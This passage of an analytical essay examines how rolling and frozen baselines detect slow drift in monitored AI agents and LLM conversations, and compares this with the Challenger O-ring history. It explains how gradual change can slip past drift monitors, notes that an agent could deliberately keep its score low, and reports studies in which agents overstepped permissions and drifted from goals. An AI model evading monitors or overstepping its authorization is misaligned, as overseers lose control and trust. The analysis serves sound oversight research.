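Small sudden drops can also go undetected. A week after a lasting drop, the 7-day average has fallen by the full amount and the 30-day average by 7/30 of it, so the gap peaks at 77% of the drop. A drop of less than 1.3 points therefore never triggers a score warning. When the alert rate is also checked, the limit is roughly 0.9 points. Four drops of 0.8 points, each a little over a month after the last, would lower the scores of related items to about 2.1 without triggering a warning from the drift checks.

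These limits assume that every run scores the same number of pairs. MOSS weights each run by its number of pairs, so a change in volume changes the limit. If both averages used these weights and the latest week's runs were twice as large as earlier ones, the 30-day average would give more weight to recent data. The two averages would be 9.3 days apart, and the limit would rise to about 0.107 points a day. If the latest week's runs were half as large as earlier ones, the limit would fall to 0.077.

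Target could lower the limit without a tradeoff by taking the last 7 days out of the 30-day baseline. The two averages would then be centered 15 days apart, and the score warning would catch declines as slow as 0.067 points a day. Microsoft similarly advises customers in its Azure documentation to keep the reference window and the production window from overlapping.

Nesen and colleagues have not yet measured how well the drift checks work. They describe the thresholds as the operators' initial choices, meant to balance sensitivity against alert fatigue, and leave measuring detection delay and false-alarm rates to future work. MOSS as a whole has run for more than six months and has found two confirmed defects in the recommendation system, but it found both through alerts about individual recommendations. Nesen and colleagues also intend the drift checks to work alongside a fixed set of examples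 that the judge rescores periodically.

Adding more windows would catch slower declines, as adding the second one did. A comparison between 30-day and 90-day averages, whose midpoints are 30 days apart, would catch declines as slow as 0.033 points a day with the same 1.0-point warning. Comparing the 7-day average with a 365-day average would lower the limit to about 0.006 points a day, or two points a year. Adding rolling windows can't lower it to zero, because every window eventually fills with drifted scores. If Target instead compared each run with a fixed launch average, a decline of 0.05 points a day would trigger the same warning on day 20, and a decline of 0.005 points a day would trigger it on day 200.

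## A simulation in which the rolling baseline absorbed an agent's drift

Security engineers described this weakness decades before anyone monitored AI agents. NIDES, an intrusion-detection system from the research institute SRI, kept a profile of each computer user's habits, updated it daily and raised an alarm when the user departed from it. Anderson, Frivold and Valdes (1994) warned in *NIDES Training Course* that someone could defeat such profiles by "slowly moving to a new norm". Scarfone and Mell (2007) repeated the warning in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, written for the US standards institute NIST, and added that a profile eventually becomes inaccurate if nobody updates it.

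In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez tries to measure the effect in AI agents by comparing three monitors on a simulated agent that drifts without ever breaking a hard rule. The paper makes a good case for keeping a fixed record, but its measurement of reference contamination is weaker than it looks.

### The agent and its three monitors

An operator admits the agent with a stated scope, and the agent's first 50 steps serve as the record of how it behaves within that scope. At each step the agent picks a tool. The simulation sorts the permitted tools into safe, boundary (close to the limits) and risky. The agent can also pass work to other agents, and the delegation depth is the length of the resulting chain. From step 50 to the end of a 300-step run, the agent's behavior changes gradually in one of three ways.

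| Scenario | First 50 steps | End of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Tool drift | 75% safe, 20% boundary, 5% risky tools | 15% safe, 75% boundary, 10% risky |
| Delegation drift | depth 1 | depth 5, with about the same tools as before |
| Context drift | 75% safe, 20% boundary, 5% risky tools | 20% safe, 60% boundary, 20% risky |

Context drift stands for a change in the agent's prompt, though in the simulation it is simply another shift in the choice of tools.

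One monitor enforces hard rules. For each action separately, it checks whether the tool is one of two forbidden tools and whether the depth exceeds 10, then reports either a violation or nothing.

Another is an anomaly detector with a rolling history. It counts how often the agent has used each tool lately, over a window of 30 steps, and compares those shares with the shares in the agent's own past. To compare two sets of shares, *P* and *Q*, it uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

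JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σ *P* log₂(*P*/*M*) + ½ Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*M*),

where *M* is the average of *P* and *Q* and the sums run over the tools. The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the two sets have no tool in common.

The last monitor is Fernandez's own, called the Invariant Measurement Layer. After the first 50 steps it freezes the share of each tool, the average depth and the standard deviation of the depth. At each later step it calculates

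*D* = 0.40 *T* + 0.35 *R* + 0.25 *L*.

*T* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the current tool shares and the frozen ones. *R* is the average risk of the tools in use, on a scale from 0 to 1 that someone sets in advance. *L* measures the change in delegation:

*L* = min(|*d* − *μ*| / 2*σ*, 1),

where *d* is the current average depth and *μ* and *σ* are the frozen average and standard deviation. To reduce noise, the monitor adds 15% of the new value of *D* to 85% of the previous smoothed value. In the main experiments, it raises an alarm when the result reaches 0.20.

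*R* doesn't use the frozen record. It would be just as high for an agent that had preferred risky tools from its first step, so about a third of the weight in this "distance from admission" goes to someone's judgment of how risky the tools are.

### Scores and alarms

| Scenario | Rolling detector, peak | Rolling detector, end | Frozen record, end | Alarm from frozen record | Steps after drift began |
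|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool drift | 0.388 | 0.270 | 0.217 | step 256 | 206 |
| Delegation drift | 0.227 | 0.201 | 0.389 | step 130 | 80 |
| Context drift | 0.334 | 0.295 | 0.213 | step 258 | 208 |

The hard rules produced no violations in any run. Fernandez designed the scenarios to have this result, so it illustrates the problem but isn't evidence of how often the problem occurs. According to the paper's abstract, comparison with the frozen record detected drift within 9 to 258 steps after the drift began, but the 258 is counted from the beginning of the run.

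Fernandez says reference contamination caused the rolling detector's scores to fall under tool and context drift. The refund example showed that this mechanism is real, but these three runs are poor evidence for it.

The paper measures contamination as the peak score minus the final score. A series can't end above its highest point, so this number is never negative, and noise alone would usually give even a steady agent some "contamination". The delegation run gives an idea of how much. The agent's tools hardly changed in that run, and the rolling detector tracks only tools, yet its score peaked at 0.227 and ended at 0.201. Most of that score is probably noise from counting tools over only 30 steps. The fall of 0.039 under context drift is small compared with that noise. Only the fall of 0.118 under tool drift stands out, and it comes from one run with one random seed.

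The timing is also odd, because the score under tool drift peaked at step 261 and then declined, although the drift apparently continued at the same speed to the end. In the refund example, the gap held steady for as long as the rise lasted. A contaminated baseline should therefore have limited the score's growth, but not lowered it while the agent was still drifting. Fernandez predicts that the rolling score will approach zero over a long enough run, which would be true of an agent that drifts and then stops. The paper repeats the scenarios over 1,000 steps, but its results for those runs leave out the rolling detector, so we can't use them to check the prediction.

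The rolling detector didn't clearly do worse than the frozen record. Under tool and context drift, its final scores were higher. The paper also attributes this to contamination, which can't be right, because contamination would lower the rolling score. The two scores are also on different scales, since one is a plain divergence and the other a smoothed mixture of three measures. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate on a steady agent and see which one detected the drift first. Fernandez gives no alarm threshold for the rolling detector, but with a threshold of 0.20 it would have been in alarm at the end of all three runs.

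*When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) describes radio monitors that learn the normal background on a band and look for rogue transmitters. A rogue stayed on the air for 800 samples, but after about 150 its anomaly score fell below the alarm threshold. The rogue was still transmitting, so the loss of the alarm was clearly a miss. Freezing the background model didn't solve the problem, because the true background kept drifting and the frozen estimate became outdated. A version that also estimated the background's rate of change recovered better, but when a rogue signal grew gradually, every version tested learned it as background.

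### An alarm that depends on distance

The most useful result in Fernandez's paper comes from comparing the short runs with the long ones. Slowing the drift to about a quarter of its speed delayed the frozen record's alarm but hardly changed how far the agent had moved by then. In the 1,000-step runs, the alarm came at step 794 for tool drift, 336 for delegation and 802 for context. Assuming the drift in each run goes from step 50 to the end, those alarms came after 78%, 30% and 79% of the change, compared with 82%, 32% and 83% in the short runs. By contrast, a slow enough drift never triggers a rolling monitor.

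If the shift was linear, safe tools had fallen from 75% of the agent's choices to about 26%, or about 80% of the full change, before the tool-drift alarm went off in the short run. The formula explains part of the delay. For the three groups of tools alone, the whole shift from 75% safe to 15% safe has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.29, which adds only 0.11 to *D* after weighting. The rest of *D* has to come from the risk scores.

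The final scores for tool and context drift were also barely above the threshold, at 0.217 and 0.213 in the short runs and 0.229 and 0.227 in the long ones. A threshold of 0.25 would probably have produced no alarm in any of these four runs. A lower threshold would have caught the drift sooner, perhaps with few false alarms, but nobody can measure the false-alarm rate from these experiments because they all contain drift. Measuring it would require runs with a steady agent, or with one that changes with its operator's approval.

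Fernandez also derives an upper limit on the delay before an alarm and reports that every alarm came within it. The check is weak because Fernandez estimates the speed of the drift from the same runs used to test the limit, and because the limits for tool and context drift fall at steps 303 and 309, after the run ends.

Two further experiments tested the monitor in real software, but not on a real agent. In one, Fernandez sent a stream of events to n8n, a program for automating workflows, and the score passed 0.30 nine steps after the behavior changed. If this version smoothed its scores in the same way, the unsmoothed score must have averaged at least 0.36 over those nine steps, up from a baseline of about 0.1. So the change was close to a sudden jump, and the result has little bearing on slow drift. In the other, a program built with the agent framework LangGraph drifted in tool use and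 delegation at the same time for 200 steps. Over six runs, the alarm came on average 126 steps into the drift, with a standard deviation of 8. The small spread shows that the calculation is stable, but because a random sampler chose the tools instead of a language model, the experiment can't show whether language models drift like this.

### A feature the detector never recorded

The frozen record did best on delegation drift, where it ended at 0.389 against the rolling detector's 0.201. The rolling detector missed this drift because it counts tools, and the agent kept using the same ones while its chain of delegation grew from one level to five. Fernandez calls this lineage blindness. Contamination did not cause it, since the detector would have missed the drift just as completely with a reference frozen on the first day. A rolling detector that recorded delegation depth might have picked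 up at least the beginning of the rise.

The comparison therefore changes both the age of the reference and the list of recorded features, and the frozen record's clearest advantage comes mostly from measuring depth. Fernandez could have separated the two changes by adding depth to the rolling detector in one test and freezing its tool shares in another.

The frozen record can also miss drift, because it summarizes an agent only by tool shares, risk scores and depth. If a refund agent still looked up every order but stopped reading the dates, its score wouldn't change, because it would be using the same tools at the same depth. The depth measure is also capped at 1. It reached that cap by step 170, when the depth was about 3 if it rose steadily, so the further growth to 5 didn't raise the score. Fernandez acknowledges that an agent might also escape detection by deliberately keeping its score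 low while drifting.

### If the agent was already misbehaving

If the refund agent was already skipping the second check on 30% of refunds at admission, the frozen record will defend that 30% indefinitely. The NIDES slides list this problem too. For insiders who misuse their privileges, as Anderson and colleagues put it, abuse is "normal". (A decline can also begin so early that no clean stretch exists to record, as happens in some conversations with language models.)

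Evidence from November 2026 suggests this is a practical worry. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models tasks that each offered a tempting shortcut the agent wasn't permitted to take. For instance, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox even though it already had the contact details it needed. The models that completed more than 90% of the tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of their runs. On 86% of the tasks, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so the shortcut was rarely necessary.

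Cao and colleagues call this "authorization drift", but they mean overstepping within a single task, and their results don't suggest that it grows over weeks. Each model's rate varied very little across repeated tests. A steady rate is a bigger problem for a baseline than a rising one, because a monitor that recorded such an agent for 50 tasks or for 500 would find about the same amount of overreach and treat it as normal. The tests were designed to provoke overreach, so the rates in ordinary work are probably lower.

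The remedy is to check behavior before adding it to the record. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, did this for language-model agents that handle airline and retail customers. Their reference contains only runs that left the company's database in the correct final state. They then tested the effect of letting some failures through the check. With a monitor that compares the text of each run with the reference, the chance that a failed run scored as more abnormal than a successful one fell from 0.857 to 0.753 when failures made up 30% of the reference (guessing would give 0.5). With a monitor that uses the model's activations at each step, it stayed at about 0.85. The activation monitor averages over steps, and most steps in a failed run look normal, so failed runs barely shift the average. The text monitor adds each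 failed run to its reference as a whole.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested a stale reference. When they made the agent's choice of words more random and scored it against the old reference, the same measure fell from 0.818 to 0.793. A new reference, built from successful runs of the changed agent, brought it back to 0.814. The loss is small, and with so few successful runs it may be chance. The procedure is more interesting than the numbers because it updates the reference without accepting everything the agent does. But it can still accept drift that the test for success doesn't detect. If a refund agent skips the second check, the database will usually still be correct, since most orders haven't been refunded before, and those runs would pass.

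### What a written permission adds

A written rule avoids this problem. The shop's rule that the agent must make the second check applies from the first day, so an agent that has always skipped the check is still breaking the rule. The standard also doesn't change until someone rewrites the rule or starts granting waivers, which is how NASA came to accept damaged seals on the space shuttle.

Cao and colleagues define a permission by the data an agent may read, the tools it may use, the scope of the task and the time it may keep working. Their test counts an action as overstepping only if it is on a list of forbidden calls prepared for that task, so an overreach nobody foresaw counts as compliant. The tasks are also hard to prepare. When people examined 20 of them, they judged the permitted route workable in only 70%.

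Fernandez uses a proof to argue that rules about single actions can miss a change in an agent's overall mix of tools. An agent that has kept to its original mix and one that has moved far from it without breaking a rule both produce an unbroken string of "no violation", so no analysis of that string can tell them apart.

Fernandez concedes that the proof doesn't cover a rule that uses the admission record at every step. The shop could also still write a rule about totals, such as "the agent may skip the second check on at most 5% of refunds in any week". The refund agent would break that rule about a month into its drift, or in the first week if it had arrived with the habit. But someone has to choose the limit, and nobody has chosen one for most of what an agent does.

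The list of violations can also be empty because an earlier filter removes every risky request before it reaches the rule engine. The engine still works, but it almost never refuses or escalates anything. Fernandez's *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), which describes the rule-enforcing layer that the later paper builds on, calls this "deviation collapse". The shop could check for it by sending the engine a request that it ought to refuse.

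## Conversations that deteriorate before the baseline is recorded

Some conversations with language models deteriorate from the start, so a monitor has no undegraded period to use as a fixed baseline. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, ran 100-turn conversations in which accuracy began to fall at the first turn.

Each conversation concerned a budget, the stock in several warehouses, a laboratory procedure or a chain of project milestones. At every turn the user reported some events, such as a delivery or a correction, and asked a question that depended on everything reported so far. A program calculated the correct answer, so Şenol could mark every turn. The models were GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B, with 30 conversations each. Şenol set the difficulty separately for each model, aiming for 75% to 92% accuracy on easy questions and 35% to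 65% on hard ones when the model answered them individually. Twelve of each model's 30 conversations were stationary, meaning they stayed easy or hard throughout. The other 18 changed difficulty at scheduled turns.

Each model went through the conversations under two conditions. In one, it received the full transcript, including its own earlier answers, right or wrong. In the other, it received only the new message and a correct summary of the current state, written by the program. For example, if the user asked how many crates a warehouse held, the summary gave the current count, but a model with the transcript had to work it out from all the deliveries and transfers so far.

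| Model | Transcript, turns 1–5 | Transcript, turns 6–20 | Transcript, turns 21–100 | Verified summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 61% | 25% | 9% | 65% |
| Llama-3 70B | 60% | 31% | 11% | 69% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61% | 31% | 8% | 71% |

Harder questions don't explain the collapse, because even in conversations that stayed easy, accuracy after turn 20 was 10% to 14% with the transcript, compared with 82% to 86% with the summary. Accuracy in the first five turns also looks low. It averaged 60%, but since 24 of the 30 conversations opened with easy questions, accuracy within the target ranges would have averaged at least 67%.

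The summary shortens the text, removes the model's earlier answers and supplies the correct state, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the three helped. In a smaller experiment that comes closer to separating them, Şenol revealed 48 math problems piece by piece and either kept or dropped the model's replies. Keeping the replies lowered final success from 90% to 69% for GPT-4o-mini and from 35% to 6% for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Scout's success rate fell from 96% to 85%, but the difference was not statistically significant.

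None of these models is close to the current frontier. Şenol had to leave out a newer open model, Gemma 4 31B, because it did too well even on the hardest questions available. The collapse may come much later or be much smaller in the best current models.

### Coherent reasoning from a wrong count

People who run a real agent rarely have the correct answer to every question, so Şenol also tested whether they could use other measures of quality as a warning. The two most relevant here are CQ and LS. CQ is 1 if the model's main answer matches the correct one and 0 if it doesn't, so its average is accuracy. LS, which stands for logical coherence, can be computed without the correct answer. A program splits the model's reasoning into steps, a separate language model estimates the probability that each step contradicts the one before, and LS is one minus the average of those probabilities.

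A reply with no contradictions therefore scores 1 even if its conclusion is wrong. A model that starts from a count of 60 crates when the warehouse holds 40 can still reason coherently from 60. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy fell from 61% in the first five turns to 8% in the last twenty, while LS fell only from 0.54 to 0.47. When the model answered the same question several times, the similarity score of its replies rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Agreement among the final answers did fall, from 0.79 to 0.64, but slowly, and most of the accuracy had been lost long before.

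### How the detectors transferred

Şenol wanted each detector to raise alarms in at most 5% of stationary conversations. With the full transcript, that limit was mostly impossible to meet for CQ, because the stationary conversations collapsed too.

The conversations with verified summaries gave the detectors a fairer test, since accuracy there changed mainly when the difficulty did. Şenol developed rules on GPT-4o-mini and applied them unchanged to Llama-3 and Gemma. A CUSUM on CQ, which adds up small deviations until they reach a limit, detected 6 of the 18 drifting conversations for Llama-3 and 1 of 18 for Gemma. For Llama-3, a threshold rule on LS raised alarms in 11 of the 18 drifting conversations (61%) and 6 of the 12 stationary ones (50%), so an alarm was almost no evidence of drift. For Gemma, the same rule raised alarms in 16 of the 18 (89%) and 3 of the 12 (25%), which is more informative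 but still five times the intended rate of false alarms.

The monitor also started late. It averaged each measure over 20 turns, so its first average came at turn 20, and it ignored the first 20 averages. The earliest possible alarm was therefore at turn 40, after the first scheduled change at turn 34. I doubt this explains most of the misses, though.

An alarm counted as a detection if it came within 33 turns of a change, and a third of the drifting conversations had only one change, at turn 51.

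A later analysis removed the delay by comparing each raw value with a fixed baseline from turns 1 to 30 and adding up the deviations with a CUSUM. In artificial data with a drop of 0.3 at turn 31, it raised an alarm by turn 33 in 45% of cases, and in nearly all cases when the drop was 0.5. The table shows its results on the conversations with verified summaries, again with limits set on GPT-4o-mini.

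| Model | Drifting conversations detected with CQ | Detected with LS | False alarms with LS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Llama-3 70B | 14 of 18 | 5 of 18 | 1 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15 of 18 | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 |

CQ did much better than before, but it also raised alarms in 3 of Llama-3's 12 stationary conversations, and it requires the correct answers. LS missed most of the drift and was usually late. Where both measures raised an alarm, the median LS alarm came 27 turns after the CQ alarm for Llama-3 and 10 turns after it for Gemma. Şenol designed this analysis after seeing the earlier results and removed the 20-turn averaging as well as the delay, so the improvement can't be credited to the fixed baseline alone. A fixed baseline also can't help detect the original collapse, most of which happened within those first 30 turns.

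Part of the difficulty is that one conversation contains little data. For a test that compares the average of *n* right-or-wrong answers with a threshold, the smallest drop in accuracy it can reliably detect is about

(1.64*σ*₀ + 0.84*σ*₁)/√*n*,

where *σ*₀ and *σ*₁ are the standard deviations of a single answer before and after the drop. The two constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detection. Starting from 80% accuracy, 20 answers can reveal a drop of 24 percentage points, and the scheduled changes were drops of only 10 to 30 points. Averaging six conversations turn by turn lowers the figure to 10 points. Pooling would not repair a bad baseline, however, because the conversations with full transcripts all collapsed at about the same time.

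### The first 20 interactions as normal

Rath's stability index uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline. In Şenol's conversations with full transcripts, accuracy over the first 20 turns averaged between 34% and 39%, so this rule would have recorded a collapse as normal behavior.

The index gives 30% of its weight to the consistency of answers, reasoning and confidence, and 25% to the choice, order and inputs of tools. Another 25% goes to coordination between agents, and the remaining 20% to answer length, types of error and how often people step in. A score of 1 means perfect stability, so an agent that makes the same mistake every day could score well unless people keep correcting it.

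Rath's often-repeated figures, a 42% fall in task success and a 3.2-fold rise in human interventions, come from a simulation of 847 workflows that used assumed characteristics of GPT-4 and Claude models. They illustrate what could happen under those assumptions and don't measure how often real agents drift. Success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, and interventions rose from 0.31 to 0.98 per task. Rath sorted the systems into "stable" and "drifted" by their index scores, which include the intervention rate, so some of the rise in interventions follows from the definition.

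### Measurements on language-model agents

Tests with actual models have had more mixed results, and some found almost no drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put agents in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, then sent them messages that pressed them to favor low-emission companies. The drift score was 0 if all the money was in stocks that fit the instructions and 1 if none of it was. Over 30 steps and 10 runs per model, GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and every other model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or near zero. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) had found some drift in all four models they tested in the same simulation, although the best one kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens.

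The newer models did worse when they continued from another model's drifted history. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a GPT-4o-mini run that had drifted and let them continue for 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning mostly drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, however, most models recovered. If the refund shop switches to a better model but keeps the old agent's history, a baseline started that day may already reflect the old agent's habits.

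Real work sessions also show an early shift. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 long sessions, mostly of software development, from 29 donors for *ContextEcho*. At ten evenly spaced points in each session, they gave a model a copy of the transcript so far and asked it an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. In a fresh chat, a model might answer that it has no preferences, but after a long session it might name Python. An LLM judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how well it kept to the usual manner of an assistant. Ding and colleagues then compared the score with the same model's score after meaningless filler text of the same length.

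The gap was already there at the first of the ten points and shrank slightly afterward. A monitor that used the first point as its baseline would have reported a small improvement. The comparison with filler text revealed the shift because it didn't depend on the session's own past.

The measured size of the shift depends heavily on the judge. The main judge's scores showed an average gap of 0.165 points, but judges from different model families disagreed even about its direction. The gap also varies widely between models. In an extension from September 2026, it was 1.20 points for Claude Opus 5 and almost zero for GPT-6. A stated fondness for Python is a change of manner and doesn't show that an agent does its work badly.

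Drift can also level off early instead of growing. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues found this in *Drift No More?* (2025) in short conversations with three open models, using GPT-4.1 as an outside reference. But an early baseline can still be sound. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026), Saebo, Gibson and colleagues gave coding agents 12 tasks in a row. Violations of the agents' instructions rose with each task in some conditions and stayed near zero in others. Where violations started near zero, the first few tasks would have made a good baseline.

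### Evidence that an early period was sound

Freezing a baseline keeps it from shifting but doesn't make it correct. Quality engineers choose a baseline in a separate step before monitoring, which Walter Shewhart, who invented the control chart, called "the most difficult job of all" in 1939. *An Overview of Phase I Analysis for Process Improvement and Monitoring* (Jones-Farmer, Woodall and colleagues, 2014) describes how engineers check that their measurements are reliable, look for unusual results, remove those with a known cause and often test whether the process meets its specification. The sample should also cover enough time to include both slow and fast variation. *Monitoring univariate processes using control charts* (Zwetsloot, Jones-Farmer and Woodall, 2024) adds an earlier phase for deciding what to measure, which it describes as mainly an engineering decision rather than a statistical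 one.

A steady record would not be enough to show that the refund agent is accurate, since Şenol's models were steady at about 10% accuracy for 80 turns. Staff would have to check a random sample of early refunds against the orders and the shop's policy. If they check *n* refunds and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Twelve refunds without errors only rule out error rates above 22%, and it takes 59 to rule out rates above 5%. Şenol applies the same formula to false alarms, so a detector that raises no alarms in 12 good conversations may still have a false-alarm rate of up to 22%.

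The shop could also run the same early requests again, each in a new session with an empty memory and a verified order record. If the new decisions differ from the originals, the agent's history had probably begun to affect its work before the baseline was complete. If they match, the agent may still have had the same fault from its first reply, so staff need to check the refunds themselves. If the original decisions fail that check and the new ones pass, the shop can build its baseline from the new ones.

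## The Challenger O-rings: how accepted damage became the standard

Engineers can base a standard on a machine's design, before there is any past behavior to compare against. NASA's design standard for the space shuttle's booster rockets was that hot gas should never touch the rubber seals in the joints. On at least 14 of the first 24 flights, gas or its heat reached the seals anyway, and NASA kept flying. On January 28, 1986, a joint in the right booster failed, and the shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

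The main record of these events is the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, William Rogers.

### What the joint was supposed to do

Each booster was a steel tube built from stacked segments. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint between segments, with putty in front of them to keep the heat away. At ignition, the pressure in the motor was supposed to push the putty inward, compress the air behind it and force the first ring, the primary, into the gap. The second ring was a backup. A similar pair of rings sealed the joint at the nozzle.

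In 1977, Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, tested this design by filling a motor case with water at about one and a half times its working pressure. Calculations had predicted that the joint would close under pressure, but it opened, by as much as 0.052 inches according to a Thiokol engineer. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable", and his branch repeated the objection in two memos in 1978 and 1979. NASA adopted larger rings and thicker shims but kept the joint.

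In 1980, NASA classified the joint as having a backup, but noted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the second ring would seal once the pressure had passed 40% of its maximum. In December 1982, Marshall reclassified the joint as a single point of failure that could destroy the vehicle and kill the crew. The shuttle program's rules required a backup for such a part, so NASA headquarters signed a waiver on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Many managers still believed the second ring would work in nearly all cases.

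### From no erosion to acceptable erosion

The first in-flight damage occurred on the shuttle's second mission, in November 1981, when hot gas eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. NASA didn't discuss it at the readiness review for the following flight. When erosion appeared again in a joint between segments, in February 1984, Thiokol filed a problem report. It calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches cut away had still held. That left a margin of about 5%. NASA approved the next flight "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion", so the working standard was no longer zero erosion.

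| Flight | Damage | Reason for continuing to fly |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | 0.053 inches of erosion on a primary ring | None given at the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Up to 0.050 inches on a primary ring between segments, and erosion at a nozzle | Less than the calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| January 1985 | Gas past the primary rings in two joints between segments, and heat on a backup ring | Consistent with earlier erosion, short exposure, backup ring |
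| April 1985 | A primary nozzle ring that eroded 0.171 inches and never sealed, and 0.032 inches of erosion on its backup | Blamed on the leak test, which NASA then changed |

The third row shows how the argument worked. In an 18-page analysis of the January 1985 flight, Thiokol warned that cold made gas leaks more likely. It concluded that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable". The version that reached NASA's top-level review was a single page that didn't mention temperature. It did mention the backup ring, which had officially not counted as a backup for more than two years.

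Some of the damage came from NASA's safety check. Before each flight, technicians tested the seals by forcing air between the two rings. The air could blow holes in the putty, and the holes later focused hot gas on the rubber. NASA raised the test pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch because the putty could hide a ring that wasn't sealing at low pressure. As the pressure rose, the share of flights with nozzle damage went from 12% to 56% and then to 88%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, told the Commission that the link between test pressure and damage had concerned him.

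O-ring erosion in the joints between segments never got deeper than it had been in 1981, but damage became more frequent and NASA accepted more kinds of it. A monitor that recorded only the greatest depth of erosion in those joints would have shown no deterioration over four years.

According to the Commission's flight-by-flight list, eight of the nine flights in 1985 returned with heat damage, erosion or leaked gas in at least one of these joints. A monitor that scored each damaged flight 1 and each undamaged flight 0 would have had a rolling baseline for that year with an average of 0.89 and a standard deviation of 0.33. The next flight, in January 1986, was also damaged, which gives a z-score of 0.3. An undamaged flight would have had a z-score of −2.7 and triggered a warning at two standard deviations.

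The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, objected to using past damage to define a safe amount of damage. Officials had claimed a safety factor of three because the erosion went only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, Feynman compared this to a bridge whose beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor because the design didn't allow for any crack. He added that the formula for predicting erosion came from fitting a curve to scattered data. Some points were twice as high as the curve, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unsurprising.

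Feynman found the same pattern in the shuttle's main engines. The rule for certifying turbine blades had apparently been that two samples must run for twice the permitted time without failure, and the US aviation authority counted a crack as a failure. Then blades cracked, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power. The old rule would have set the limit below half that time, but NASA set it at the full 1,375 seconds. NASA also argued that only a completely broken blade was a failure, and by that definition no engine had ever failed.

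### A launch constraint and six waivers

In June 1985, engineers took apart a nozzle joint from the April flight and found the damage in the last row of the table. The erosion of 0.171 inches was almost twice the calculated maximum. In response, Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle, a formal status for problems serious enough to stop a launch, but he then waived it for each of the next six flights.

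He justified this by arguing that the leak test on that joint had used only 100 pounds per square inch, so the putty had probably hidden a ring that was never able to seal, whereas a test at 200 pounds would expose such a ring. The astronaut Sally Ride, another member of the Commission, suggested to him that if the calculation had failed for the nozzle, NASA should also have distrusted it for the joints between segments. NASA had put no constraint on those joints.

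A 1980 Marshall letter allowed a constraint to be lifted only if someone resolved the problem or showed good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the coming flight. Mulloy told the Commission about a different test, which asked whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the earlier analysis still held. The two tests give different answers when damage is frequent. Five of the six flights flown under waivers came back with heat damage or erosion in a nozzle joint, and this damage was within experience because it kept occurring.

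In December 1985, Marshall asked Thiokol to close long-open problems, and Thiokol requested closure of the O-ring problem although it was still working on a repair. When Rogers asked the engineer Brian Russell why, he answered, "Because I was asked to do it." Staff marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, which Mulloy later called an error. Nobody had mentioned the constraint at Challenger's final readiness review on January 15, and the Commission found that the senior officials responsible for the launch did not know about the constraint or the six waivers.

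### The night before the launch

On January 27, the forecast for the next morning was below freezing. Thiokol's bench tests in 1985 had shown that the O-rings sprang back more slowly in the cold. When engineers pulled the metal away from a compressed ring, as happens at ignition, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

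In a conference call that evening, Thiokol's engineers recommended not launching with the seals below 53°F. They took that figure from the coldest earlier flight, in January 1985, which had damaged two joints between segments, so even their cautious lower limit was the temperature of a flight with damage.

Still, a comparison with past flights was enough to raise the alarm that night, because the change was sudden. In the Commission's list, the joint temperatures of the first 24 flights average 70°F, with a standard deviation of about 7°F. Challenger's joint temperature at launch was 31°F, more than five standard deviations below average.

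The managers at Marshall objected that the evidence was weak, since a flight at 75°F had also leaked gas. Mulloy added that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without it. Thiokol's representatives left the call for half an hour, and a senior vice president told Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to put on his "management hat". They returned and recommended launching. Lund later told the Commission that Thiokol had been trying to prove the motor wouldn't work, when it normally had to prove that it would.

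Although better evidence was available, the managers had compared temperatures only among the flights with damage, which showed no pattern. When the Commission included the undamaged flights, it counted damage on 3 of 20 flights at 66°F or above and on all 4 flights at 63°F or below. These figures cover only the joints between segments, and nozzle O-rings were damaged on warm days too.

### Vaughan's explanation

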